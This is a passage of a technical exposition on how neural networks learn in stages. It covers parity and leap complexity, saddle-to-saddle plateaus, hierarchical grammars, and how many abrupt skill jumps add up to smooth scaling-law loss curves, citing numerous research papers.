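The plateau also depends on how we measure training. With a batch of about d^k examples, the relevant bits stand out after one gradient step, so there is no plateau if we count steps, but the computer still has to process all those examples.

### How large a leap is too large

The first premise is plausible only for large leaps. With 1,000 inputs, the conjectured number of training steps, ignoring constant factors, is about a million for a leap of 3, a trillion for a leap of 5 and 10²¹ for a leap of 8. A network can therefore learn a task with a leap of 3 without any intermediate steps. More training extends this range slowly, since raising the leap by one multiplies the number of training steps by a thousand.

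Even for large leaps, the premise fails for some conceivable forms of gradient training. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that a network trained by SGD on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities of any size. The starting weights set up the network so that the training updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. These weights don't depend on which target the network will learn.

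The result does not hold for gradient descent with large batches and a little noise. Abbe and Sandon measure how well one randomly chosen target predicts another by averaging the square of their correlation. For parities of k bits, this average is about 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k bits from d. Batches of m examples add about 1/m to it. When the total is tiny, gradient descent learns almost nothing. With m = 1, the total is at least 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out, since a single example carries details that are lost when many examples are averaged.

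Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train a network this way, and they conjecture that networks with ordinary random starting weights do fail on such targets. The premise should therefore be limited to ordinary training from a random start. This excludes fine-tuning, which continues training from an already trained model.

The premise also concerns only what a model learns through changes to its weights. A trained language model given a list of examples in its prompt might find the hidden bits by writing out Gaussian elimination, which it could have learned from mathematics texts. That would not contradict the results on learning parity from input–answer pairs.

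### Lower exponents from transformed labels

The leap describes a learner that uses the labels unchanged. A learner that first squares or cubes them can sometimes find a signal at a lower degree. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) defines a version of the leap that accounts for such transformations when the target depends on a few directions in Gaussian inputs.

Suppose the learner has already found some of the relevant directions. Let z_S be the input along those directions, z_⊥ the input along the relevant directions still missing, and y the label. The next leap is the smallest degree k for which

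E[T(y, z_S) · q(z_⊥)] ≠ 0

for some function T and some polynomial q of degree k with mean zero. The learner adds the directions revealed at that degree and repeats the process. The generative leap is the largest k it needs along the way. The ordinary leap follows the same procedure but allows only T = y · g(z_S), so the label itself stays untransformed.

The two can differ a lot. The target y = z³ − 3z, which kept a five-layer network on a plateau in the previous section, has an ordinary leap of 3. Its average product with z is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. If we cube the label first, the average becomes

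E[y³z] = E[z¹⁰] − 9E[z⁸] + 27E[z⁶] − 27E[z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

Labels above 2 occur only when z is above 2. Cubing the labels gives these more weight, so the smaller ones no longer cancel them out. The generative leap is therefore 1.

Ordinary training can produce a similar effect when it reuses examples. After a gradient step on an example, the network's output for that example depends on its label, so a second step on the same example involves powers of the label. Damian and colleagues cite several studies in which SGD with reused samples learned targets with a single relevant direction, using resources that depended on the generative version of the exponent.

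Transforming the labels doesn't help with parity, because the labels are only +1 and −1, so any function of a label y has the form a + by. For Gaussian inputs, the parity sign(z₁⋯z_r) has a generative leap of r, the same as its ordinary leap. Damian and colleagues give a better algorithm, which needs about d^(r/2) examples. With r = 10 and d = 100, it needs 10¹⁰ examples, compared with the 10¹⁸ steps that the leap conjecture gives for SGD. But the algorithm is a specially designed spectral method, not neural network training, and the number of examples it needs still rises steeply with r.

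Damian and colleagues also show that if we take any noiseless target that isn't constant and mix its relevant inputs with almost any matrix, the generative leap is at most 2. This suggests that targets as hard as parity are exceptional. Other targets can still be hard to learn, because the result concerns only how the number of samples needed grows with d. The constant factor can be enormous, and they give an example in which they expect it to grow exponentially with the number of relevant directions.

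Wrong labels don't remove the need for low-degree signals either. In *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) study targets with finitely many label values, some of them corrupted. Until the learner has enough useful directions to predict well, it can find another by examining signals of degree at most m. The computation their algorithm needs grows about as d^m, and they prove that for statistical query algorithms it must grow as d to a power proportional to m. Changing the algorithm changes which leaps require a lot of computation, but some leaps still do.

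### Parity with unbalanced bits

Parity is hard only because its bits are balanced. Suppose each bit is still independent but has mean m, so that it equals +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. Write each bit as

x_i = m + s·u_i, with s = √(1 − m²),

where u_i has mean 0 and variance 1. For two bits, the product is

x₁x₂ = m² + ms·u₁ + ms·u₂ + s²·u₁u₂.

The single-bit terms appear without anyone adding them to the target. A product of k bits expands in the same way into a term for every subset of the relevant bits, so the parity becomes a staircase with leap 1.

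A learner can identify the relevant bits from their correlations with the label. For a relevant bit, the average of the label times x_i is m^(k−1), because x_i² = 1. Subtracting the product of their separate averages, m^k · m, gives a covariance of m^(k−1)(1 − m²). For an irrelevant bit, the average of the product and the product of the averages are both m^(k+1), so the covariance is zero.

Distinguishing this signal from random variation takes about 1/(m^(2k−2)(1 − m²)) examples. The table compares that number with the conjectured requirement for balanced bits when d = 100.

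| Share of bits equal to +1 | Mean m | 4 relevant bits | 10 relevant bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 million | 10¹⁸ |
| 55% | 0.1 | 1 million | 10¹⁸ |
| 75% | 0.5 | 85 | 350,000 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 11 | 150 |

These are rough counts for detecting one relevant bit. Finding all the relevant bits among a hundred takes somewhat more, and the network must then learn to combine them. A mean of 0.1 does not help because the random starting weights, of size 1/√d = 0.1, already provide correlations of that size. With a stronger imbalance, the count falls sharply and barely depends on d.

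Unbalanced inputs are therefore an example of the argument's conclusion, since the data supply the intermediate steps. These steps are small correlations between single inputs and the answer, which exist because some inputs are more common than others. But they don't look like an easier skill that someone could test.

### Steps supplied by worked solutions

Supervision can supply intermediate steps more directly. Kim and Suzuki train a one-layer transformer to write down intermediate results before its answer, a simplified form of chain of thought. To compute a parity of k bits, the model multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on until it reaches the answer. With 32 relevant bits, this takes 31 products in five levels.

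The training labels include every intermediate product. To learn one of them, the model only has to find the two earlier entries that are multiplied to give it. Multiplying the label by both entries always gives 1 for the right pair, but averages close to zero for a wrong pair. With somewhat more than d² examples, the right pair stands out from the random variation.

Kim and Suzuki's first theorem for this model uses teacher forcing, which means the model receives the correct earlier results during training instead of its own. It learns any parity in a single gradient step from about d^(2+ε) examples, for any positive ε. Without teacher forcing, a mistake at one level corrupts the results at every level above it. Kim and Suzuki add a filter that blanks out later results until the earlier ones are informative, and they round the weights after each update. The model then learns one level per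 step, taking log₂ k steps in all.

For comparison, they prove a lower bound for models trained only on final answers, when k grows in proportion to d. With exponentially many examples, such a model needs more than any polynomial number of gradient steps. With only polynomially many, the bound is much smaller, at about d^(ε/4) steps for d^(11+ε) examples. For d = 64 and ε = 4, this means that a model trained on about 10²⁷ examples needs at least roughly 64 steps. The proof also assumes that the errors in the gradient can be chosen in the least helpful way.

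The experiment is more convincing at realistic sizes. Kim and Suzuki trained four versions of the model on 100,000 examples with 64 bits, 32 of them relevant. The version trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately. The version that wrote out its steps without teacher forcing or a filter got better at the intermediate results but never at the final answer. The other two versions solved the task.

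With teacher forcing, the loss on the intermediate results fell steadily after an initial delay. The loss on the final answer dropped only near the end, when the last level became learnable, even though the earlier levels were steps toward it.

The model had a lot of help. Its fixed feedforward layer already turned the average of two bits into their product, so training only had to determine which positions to combine. The intermediate labels also gave gradient descent information about the relevant bits that it can't get from the final answer alone. The result shows that worked solutions can help a lot, but not that a model would develop such steps by itself.

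### Steps supplied by easier examples

A model can also learn the steps from easier versions of the same task, without seeing a worked solution to any problem. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a task that alternates between looking something up in the prompt and recalling something from memory. In their example, the model is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked what day John plays. The model has to recall that quarterbacks play football.

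In the mathematical version, there are N items. A permutation is a rule that sends each item to a different item. The prompt contains k permutations, σ₁ to σ_k, and the model must learn k hidden ones, π₁ to π_k. Starting from item x, the correct answer is

σ_k(π_k(⋯σ₁(π₁(x))⋯)).

If every training example involves all k rounds, partial solutions are uncorrelated with the answer, much as in parity. Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical query algorithm then needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k. By the usual conversion from precision to examples, either the computing time or the number of examples must grow as N to a power proportional to k. About kN log N examples contain enough information to determine the solution, so the difficulty is again in searching for it.

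Adding examples with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k rounds lets a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers learn the task from about k⁴N⁶ examples of each length, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling k multiplies this number by 16, whereas it would square a quantity of the form N^(ck). The first layer learns single rounds. Each later layer joins two chains from the layer below, which doubles the length the model can handle.

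The easy examples don't have to come first in training. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for training on a mixture of all lengths from the beginning. Until a layer has learned its part, it spreads its attention evenly over all positions and passes no useful signal upward. The layers above it then receive almost no gradient, so the lower layers learn first even when the examples are mixed.

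| Task | Final answers to hard examples only | With steps supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, with k proportional to d | More than polynomially many gradient steps, given exponentially many examples | One gradient step on about d^(2+ε) examples, with teacher forcing |
| k-fold composition | Examples or computing time of N to a power proportional to k | About k⁴N⁶ examples of each length |

The proofs apply to a transformer with some weights fixed in advance and the rest updated in a few very large steps, so Wang and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer on the four-round task. It learned the task from 100,000 examples divided evenly among one, two and four rounds, while a model trained only on four-round examples did not. This agrees with the theory, but the test was small, the chain was short, and the second model might have learned the task with longer training.

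### What follows for real text

Ordinary text has several of these features, and each could supply intermediate steps. Besides the uneven and interdependent words already mentioned, it includes short sums alongside long ones, and textbooks with worked solutions. But dependence between words can also mislead a learner, because an irrelevant word that usually accompanies a relevant one will also correlate with the answer.

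The lower bounds for parity don't apply to text, because its inputs aren't independent and balanced. Nobody can yet compute the leap of a real language task, so we can't say that a particular ability was too hard to learn without intermediate steps. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent natural language and programming tasks contain subtasks like parity.

If learnable tasks must come with intermediate steps, a model may learn a solution that it can build up gradually and never find a more efficient one that can't be built up that way. This is a conjecture about language models, based on results for artificial targets.

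The theory does support the claim that if a model learned an ability through ordinary training from a random start, and that ability would otherwise require a large leap, then the training must have contained some simpler signal. This signal might be an easier skill that we could test for, or it might just as well be a slight imbalance in word frequencies that no one would think to measure.

The argument also starts from abilities that models have already learned. Tasks without intermediate steps could be common in text but missing from this sample because models failed to learn them. So even if every known ability had intermediate steps, the next one might not. A model can suddenly acquire an ability that has no intermediate steps if learning it directly takes no more training than the budget allows.

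## Why training moves in plateaus and drops

Many of the small networks described so far learn in stages, with the loss staying flat for a long time, dropping quickly, and going flat again. One explanation involves saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero even though some nearby settings have a lower loss. The top of a mountain pass is similar, because the ground there is level but slopes down into a valley on either side.

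A network with very small starting weights often begins near a saddle point. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The gradient is tiny, so the loss barely moves.
2. In at least one downhill direction, the slope is proportional to the distance already covered, so the distance grows exponentially. The first doublings are too small to affect the loss.
3. Once the distance is large, the loss falls quickly.
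4. The weights settle near another saddle point, where the network has learned something new and the gradient is again tiny.

Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

### A network with two components to learn

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived equations for how a two-layer linear network, which has no activation function, learns during training. Such a network can learn only linear relations, which a single layer could also represent. Its training is still nonlinear, because the gradient on each layer depends on the weights of the other.

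The relation between inputs and outputs breaks down into components. Each component pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together in the training data. The network represents a component with two weights: v leads from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and w leads from there to the output pattern. The product vw should end up equal to s. With very small training steps, the weights follow

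dv/dt = w(s − vw) and dw/dt = v(s − vw).

If both weights are zero, neither moves, so zero is a saddle point. If both start at the same small size a, they stay equal. At first vw is negligible, which leaves dw/dt ≈ sw. The weight therefore grows as a·e^(st) and reaches a size of about 1 after a time of

t ≈ (1/s) ln(1/a).

Strong components therefore grow sooner than weak ones. The table shows two components, with strengths 3 and 1, whose weights all start at 0.001. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

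| Time | Strong component (target 3) | Weak component (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The loss drops twice, around times 2.5 and 7, with a plateau in between. The weak component grows throughout the run. Between times 3 and 5 it becomes about 50 times larger, but the loss falls only from 0.51 to 0.48.

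The strong and weak components evolve independently in this calculation, so the weak one would take just as long to learn if the strong one were missing. The strong component is learned first but does not help with learning the weak one, unlike z₁ in a staircase function, which helps with learning later terms. Both cases can produce steps in the loss.

The drops look sharper when the weights start smaller. If the weights start at one millionth instead of one thousandth, the plateaus last roughly twice as long, but each drop takes as long as before, so it fills a smaller share of the run.

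The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that already line up with the components. In simulations, linear networks that started with small random weights followed it closely. A nonlinear network on the same task did too, though Saxe and colleagues expected the nonlinear result to depend on the problem.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) studies what happens when the weights don't line up at the start. The network first turns towards the right patterns while its output stays near zero and the loss stays at its starting value. How long this takes doesn't depend on the starting size of the weights. The components then grow in order of strength, after waits that do depend on that size. As with parity, the network makes progress during the first plateau that the loss doesn't show.

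Two of their other results limit how far the table generalises. When the number of components grows in proportion to the size of the network, the separate drops merge into a continuous decline. The waiting time is also logarithmic only with two layers. In a three-layer linear network that already lines up with the data, it is proportional to 1/a, so with a = 0.001 the wait is on the order of 1,000 time units instead of 7.

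### Plateaus as smaller networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. It describes each network in terms of its units, which are neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across the input) or attention heads.

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached the lowest loss it can, and we add another neuron with all its weights at zero. For common activation functions such as ReLU, the output stays the same and the gradient on the new neuron is zero. Training therefore stops at this point, even though the larger network could reach a lower loss by using the new neuron. Copying an existing unit and splitting its output weight between the original and the copy has the same result, and this works for units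 of any kind. Every larger network of the same design therefore contains the small network's best solution, usually as a saddle point.

The paths between these points also keep the network simple. Two identical units receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A large network whose units are nearly identical, or nearly all zero, behaves for a while like a smaller one. In each cycle, it starts using one or a few more units. A ReLU network gains kinks in its output, and an attention model gains working heads.

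Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why the new units arrive one after another. In linear networks, the cause is the data. Its components differ in strength, so the network learns them at different rates, as in the table above.

In linear self-attention, which leaves out the step that turns attention scores into proportions, the plateaus and drops come from the starting weights. A head's weight w grows roughly as dw/dt = w², so a small early lead becomes a large one. If one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at about 0.04.

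This difference leads to separate predictions for the two kinds of network, which simulations with three components confirmed.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Almost no effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Component strengths closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Component strengths exactly equal | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

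Adding heads shortens the plateaus because it brings the largest starting values closer together. Making the strengths equal removes the data's contribution to the staging, so any later plateaus must come from the starting weights.

The number of plateaus depends on how many groups of components the network has to learn separately. If one unit can solve the whole task, as in a linear network with a single output, there are no intermediate plateaus.

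Larger random starting weights also shorten the plateaus, and very large ones generally eliminate the stages. But a network with large starting weights can still learn in stages if those weights make it act like a smaller network. In that case the loss falls immediately and the plateaus come later, so a fast start doesn't rule out later jumps.

The account does not cover every architecture. Networks with tanh activations probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. The results on the location of saddle points apply to deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues analysed the movement between saddles only for two-layer networks. For deeper networks, they offer a conjecture supported by simulations.

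### Artificial languages with hidden structure

A linear network's components are too simple to resemble grammar. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced an artificial language called the random hierarchy model. A label expands into a short group of symbols, each of those expands into another group, and so on until only visible tokens remain. Every symbol has several possible expansions, chosen at random when the language is created, and no two symbols share an expansion.

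For example, the label P might expand to AB, A to either xy or zz, and B to either yx or xz. The strings xyyx and zzyx both have the label P, because xy and zz are synonyms for A. A network that learns the synonyms can treat each pair as one symbol and solve a shorter problem.

Deep networks needed about n·m^L examples to learn the labels, where n is the number of labels, m is the number of expansions per symbol and L is the number of levels. With ten labels, ten expansions per symbol and three levels of pairs, that is about 10,000 of the language's 100 million strings. Two-layer networks needed a sizeable fraction of all the strings.

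Synonyms are detectable because they have the same correlations with the label. These correlations exist only because the random choice of rules makes some tokens slightly more common under some labels. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a version of the model without these correlations, in which no low-level feature predicts the feature above it. The smallest binary case of this version is parity, so a hierarchy doesn't provide usable steps by itself.

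The shape of the learning curve depends on what the network has to predict. When it predicts the label, its accuracy rises in a single S-shaped curve as training data increases, but when it predicts the last token from the earlier ones, it improves in steps.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, explain why training moves in plateaus and drops. Tokens in the same small group as the last token correlate with it most strongly, so the network learns to use them before tokens in more distant branches. Each additional level of the hierarchy requires about m² times as many examples, where m is the number of expansions per symbol. With ten expansions, that is 100 times as many.

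### Transformers that learn a grammar level by level

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on grammars with three levels and eight possible symbols at each level. Each symbol could expand into either two or three others, so the model had to infer where the groups began and ended. The model received all but the last token of a sentence and had to predict that token.

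The test used only sentences in which every symbol had expanded into three, giving 27 tokens. Such sentences made up about one in 8,000 training examples. The grammar could produce more than 10¹⁶ of them, too many to memorise.

The loss fell in stages, and Parley could calculate what the loss should be at each one. In the earliest stage, the model uses only the two tokens before the missing one. It can't tell whether the last three tokens form one group or whether only the last two belong together. If v is the number of tokens and f is the fraction of possible groups that the grammar allows, the expected loss is approximately

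ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2.

With v = 8 and f = 1/4, this comes to about 0.69 + 0.52 = 1.21. Once the model can distinguish groups of two from groups of three, the 0.52 disappears. For the later stages, Parley calculated the best possible prediction for a model that had learned only the lowest two levels of the grammar, and for one that had learned all three.

Parley also trained probes to read hidden symbols from the model's activations. These symbols belong to the grammar but never appear in the text. At each stage, the probes could read a symbol they couldn't read before.

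| Stage | Earlier tokens used | Newly readable symbol | Checkpoint tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 2 | None | Step 1,024 |
| 1b | 5 | Parent of tokens 22–24 | Step 16,384 |
| 2 | 8 | Parent of tokens 19–21 | Step 262,144 |
| 3 | 26 | Higher-level symbol above tokens 1–9 | Step 2,097,152 |

In stage 1b, the model recognises tokens 22–24 as a group of three, so it can infer that the final three tokens almost certainly form a group too. But the identity of their parent does not yet help it narrow down the last token, because it also needs the neighbouring parent, which becomes readable in stage 2.

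The model also used its layers differently as training progressed. Early on, the first few layers did nearly all the useful computation. By the end, the highest-level symbol could be read out halfway through the network, and the later layers used it to refine the prediction. A three-layer transformer did not reach the final loss even after about ten million steps, while six- and twelve-layer models did.

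The loss in this run fell in distinct drops, but with each drop the model learned another level of the grammar, or part of one. Until stage 3, the model would have failed a test that required information from the start of the sentence. Such a test would not have detected the two lower levels, which the model had learned by then.

Parley probed one representative checkpoint per stage, so the probes do not establish exactly when each symbol became readable. It could have happened well before the drop in loss or during it. The loss calculations show that the model needs information from the lower levels to reach the final stage, but Parley did not test how much longer training would take if the model had to learn all the levels at once.

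### Simple word statistics before complex ones

A related order appears in a transformer's embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) found that when training starts from small weights, embeddings first reflect how each token relates to the answer on its own, and only later how it relates to the answer in combination with other tokens. The terms for combinations multiply more small weights together, so they have little influence at first.

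This order can delay learning. In ordinary addition, a larger number makes a larger sum more likely, so each number alone helps predict the answer. In modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, a single number may not help at all. In that case, the early embeddings all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the model made no progress until combinations of numbers began to affect its learning.

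Yao and colleagues tested this by training a model to add pairs of numbers from 1 to 20 and give the remainder after division by M. When M was 4, 5, 10 or 20, all remainders were equally common and the model needed thousands of passes through the data. For values of M that don't divide 20, some remainders were slightly more common than others, which again gave the model an easier signal, and it learned much faster.

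They also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. Among the 200 most frequent tokens, those usually followed by similar tokens quickly developed similar embeddings. This match peaked early, then weakened to a stable level, which suggests that the embeddings were also picking up other information.

The evidence for what replaced it is less clear. A statistic that also included one earlier token predicted the embeddings well from soon after the start of training, so the two kinds of information were not learned in cleanly separate stages. The result supports the idea that learning from real text follows an order, but it does not show plateaus in the loss.

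### What does not carry over to large models

As with the leap, we can calculate these waiting times and loss levels only for artificial tasks. If a large model's loss went flat, we could not use these formulas to tell which capability, if any, it was about to learn.

Mixed text also contains many patterns that differ greatly in frequency. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart made some expansions in their artificial language much more common than others, as some words are in real text. For label prediction, this replaced the single S-shaped rise with an initial delay followed by a long, gradual decline in error. So a loss curve without visible steps isn't evidence that a large model's individual skills arrive smoothly.

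Parley's models were also trained only on the final token of each sentence, whereas language models learn from every token. Later tokens have more context before them than early ones, so the stages for different positions could overlap.

The link to the internal workings of large transformers is also uncertain. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies saddle-to-saddle dynamics in ordinary multi-head attention, but on a synthetic task where some earlier positions matter more than others. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have not fully established whether the same dynamics explain how attention heads specialise in realistic transformers. Even if they do, a transformer could become more complex by using more heads, neurons or layers, and Zhang and colleagues leave open which it adds at each stage.

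## How many small jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve

A language model's total loss is an average over millions of predictions of many kinds. A sudden improvement on one rare kind hardly moves that average, so thousands of such improvements at different times can add up to a smooth decline. The plateaus and drops near saddle points could all be present but hidden in the total because they overlap.

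### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They wanted to reconcile two observations. Some abilities appear abruptly, yet the loss falls as a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in model size or training cuts it by about the same percentage. They make three assumptions:

1. What a model learns consists of separate skills, which they call quanta. The model has either learned a skill completely or not at all.
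2. It learns the most useful skills first.
3. The k-th most used skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive number.

Suppose each prediction relies on a single skill, and the loss on it falls from 1 to 0 when the model learns that skill. After n skills, the remaining loss is the share of predictions that rely on all the others:

L(n) = C · Σ_{k>n} k^−(a+1) ≈ C · ∫_n^∞ k^−(a+1) dk = (C/a) · n^−a

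The constant C makes the shares add up to 1. The remaining loss is therefore proportional to n^−a, which is a power law.

Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. If the first skill takes T training steps, the n-th takes T·n^(a+1). The table uses a = 1 and T = 100.

| Skill | Share of predictions | Step at which the model learns it | Loss remaining afterwards |
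|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | 100 | 39% |
| 2nd | 15% | 400 | 24% |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 900 | 17% |
| 10th | 0.61% | 10,000 | 5.8% |
| 100th | 0.006% | 1,000,000 | 0.6% |

The first few jumps would be obvious on a graph, but later ones are smaller. The n-th skill removes only about a/n of the remaining loss, so if a is 1, the hundredth skill removes about 1%. On the predictions that rely on that skill, the loss still drops from 1 to 0 in a single step.

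For real language models the exponent is much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured a ≈ 0.083 from the losses of Pythia models of different sizes. With that value, halving the remaining loss would take about 4,000 times as many skills.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested this idea by training small networks on 500 parity tasks at once, with task frequencies that followed a power law. Extra input bits indicated which parity to compute. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the total loss fell smoothly. Rare tasks took longer to learn, but the delay was smaller than the paper's theory assumes, so the total loss fell faster than predicted.

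Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 tasks. The fall in total loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on one task. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, derive the same pattern mathematically for a two-layer network trained to imitate another network. The trained network learns each of the other network's neurons abruptly, while the total loss follows a smooth power law.

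The quantization model treats skills as independent. As in the earlier quiz on capital cities, learning one skill doesn't make the next easier, and only frequency determines the order in which a model learns them. A loss curve can therefore be smooth even if the model learns each skill abruptly and none builds on another.

### Does real text divide into such skills?

Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia model sizes. Some tokens improved sharply at one size, but most improved at several. They suggest that most tokens rely on several skills, each learned at a different size, but concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could come from differences between random seeds.

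The researchers tried to find the skills directly by grouping tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model continues a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08. But this is a weak test. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave about 1.1 on the parity tasks, where the true exponent was 1.4.

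The power law also doesn't show whether networks learn skills in jumps or gradually. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives power-law scaling from a different model, which suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

### The domino effect

Learning one skill can also affect when a network learns another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long it would have taken if learning time depended only on frequency. Performance on it began to improve quickly just as the network finished learning the common task. They call this the domino effect.

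The cause is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The experiments used Adam, a standard choice for language models. The effect is clearest in a simpler relative, SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Suppose that for some weight the common task has a gradient of 10 and the rare task a gradient of −1. The sum is 9, so the weight moves in the direction that suits the common task. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient vanishes, and the remaining −1 moves the weight just as far per step as the 9 did.

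Liu and colleagues summarise this competition in what they call the Resource model. Let u_i be the part of skill i that the network has still to learn, and p_i the skill's frequency. In suitable units of time, and leaving out a term for wasted effort,

du_i/dt = −p_i·u_i / Σ_j p_j·u_j.

Total progress has a fixed speed, and the skills share it in proportion to p_i·u_i. For two skills with frequencies 1 and 0.1, the equation gives these results:

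| Time | Common skill learned | Rare skill learned | Rare skill learned if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.9 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The network learns the common skill first, which only delays the rare one. Without the common skill, it would have learned 90% of the rare skill by time 0.9 instead of 1.9. Learning of the rare skill speeds up as the common one nears completion, which could easily look like one skill building on another.

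Real dependence can produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally common tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network started to learn the third task right after it had mastered the first two. The researchers then replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally complicated but shares no bits with the other tasks. The network took much longer to learn this replacement, so learning the two shorter parities had helped it learn the original third task. This agrees with leap complexity, because the original third task adds no new bits to the first two, while the replacement adds four.

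A network may also skip an available stepping stone. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task combined the answer to its "parent" task with another parity. When child examples were 1.1 times as common as parent examples, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the mix of training data determined the order in which the network learned them.

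### Splitting the loss by direction

In these experiments the researchers designed the skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for skills that nobody had specified beforehand. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by example and also by direction in weight space, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. It has three steps:

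1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the slope of the loss changes fastest, leaving out directions already found.
2. For each example and each direction, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction. This is roughly the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it.
3. Add up these changes over training to get one curve per example and direction, then group examples with similar curves.

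If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.1, that movement accounts for a drop of 0.2. Movement in another direction might add 0.2 at the same time, leaving the example's ordinary loss unchanged.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first applied POLCA to a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the digits' positions, such as tens or hundreds. These groups did not separate digits that need a carry from those that don't, and at most 51% of the digits in any group needed one. In the best POLCA group, 97% did. In 36% of the POLCA groups, the main change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

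They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and kept 26 directions. In 22 of these, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. For example, one group consisted of places where the model predicts "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth.

### Learning times of single tokens

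Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, worked at a much larger scale, with more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the main run, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on the same test tokens at many checkpoints. Each token counts together with its context, so the same word in two sentences is two tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each token's loss:

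loss at time t ≈ final loss + drop · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The learning time τ is the middle of the drop in a token's loss, and λ is the drop's sharpness. Many tokens had early learning times and fewer had later ones, roughly following a power law. Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's drop with one standard shape, placed at that token's learning time. The result closely matched the speed at which the real total loss fell. On this account, the total loss falls quickly because many tokens are going through their drops at once.

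The same description also fitted 50 runs that varied the amount of training data and 60 that varied the size of the model. On average, the model learned tokens in books and general web text early and tokens in code late. It also learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that require a long context.

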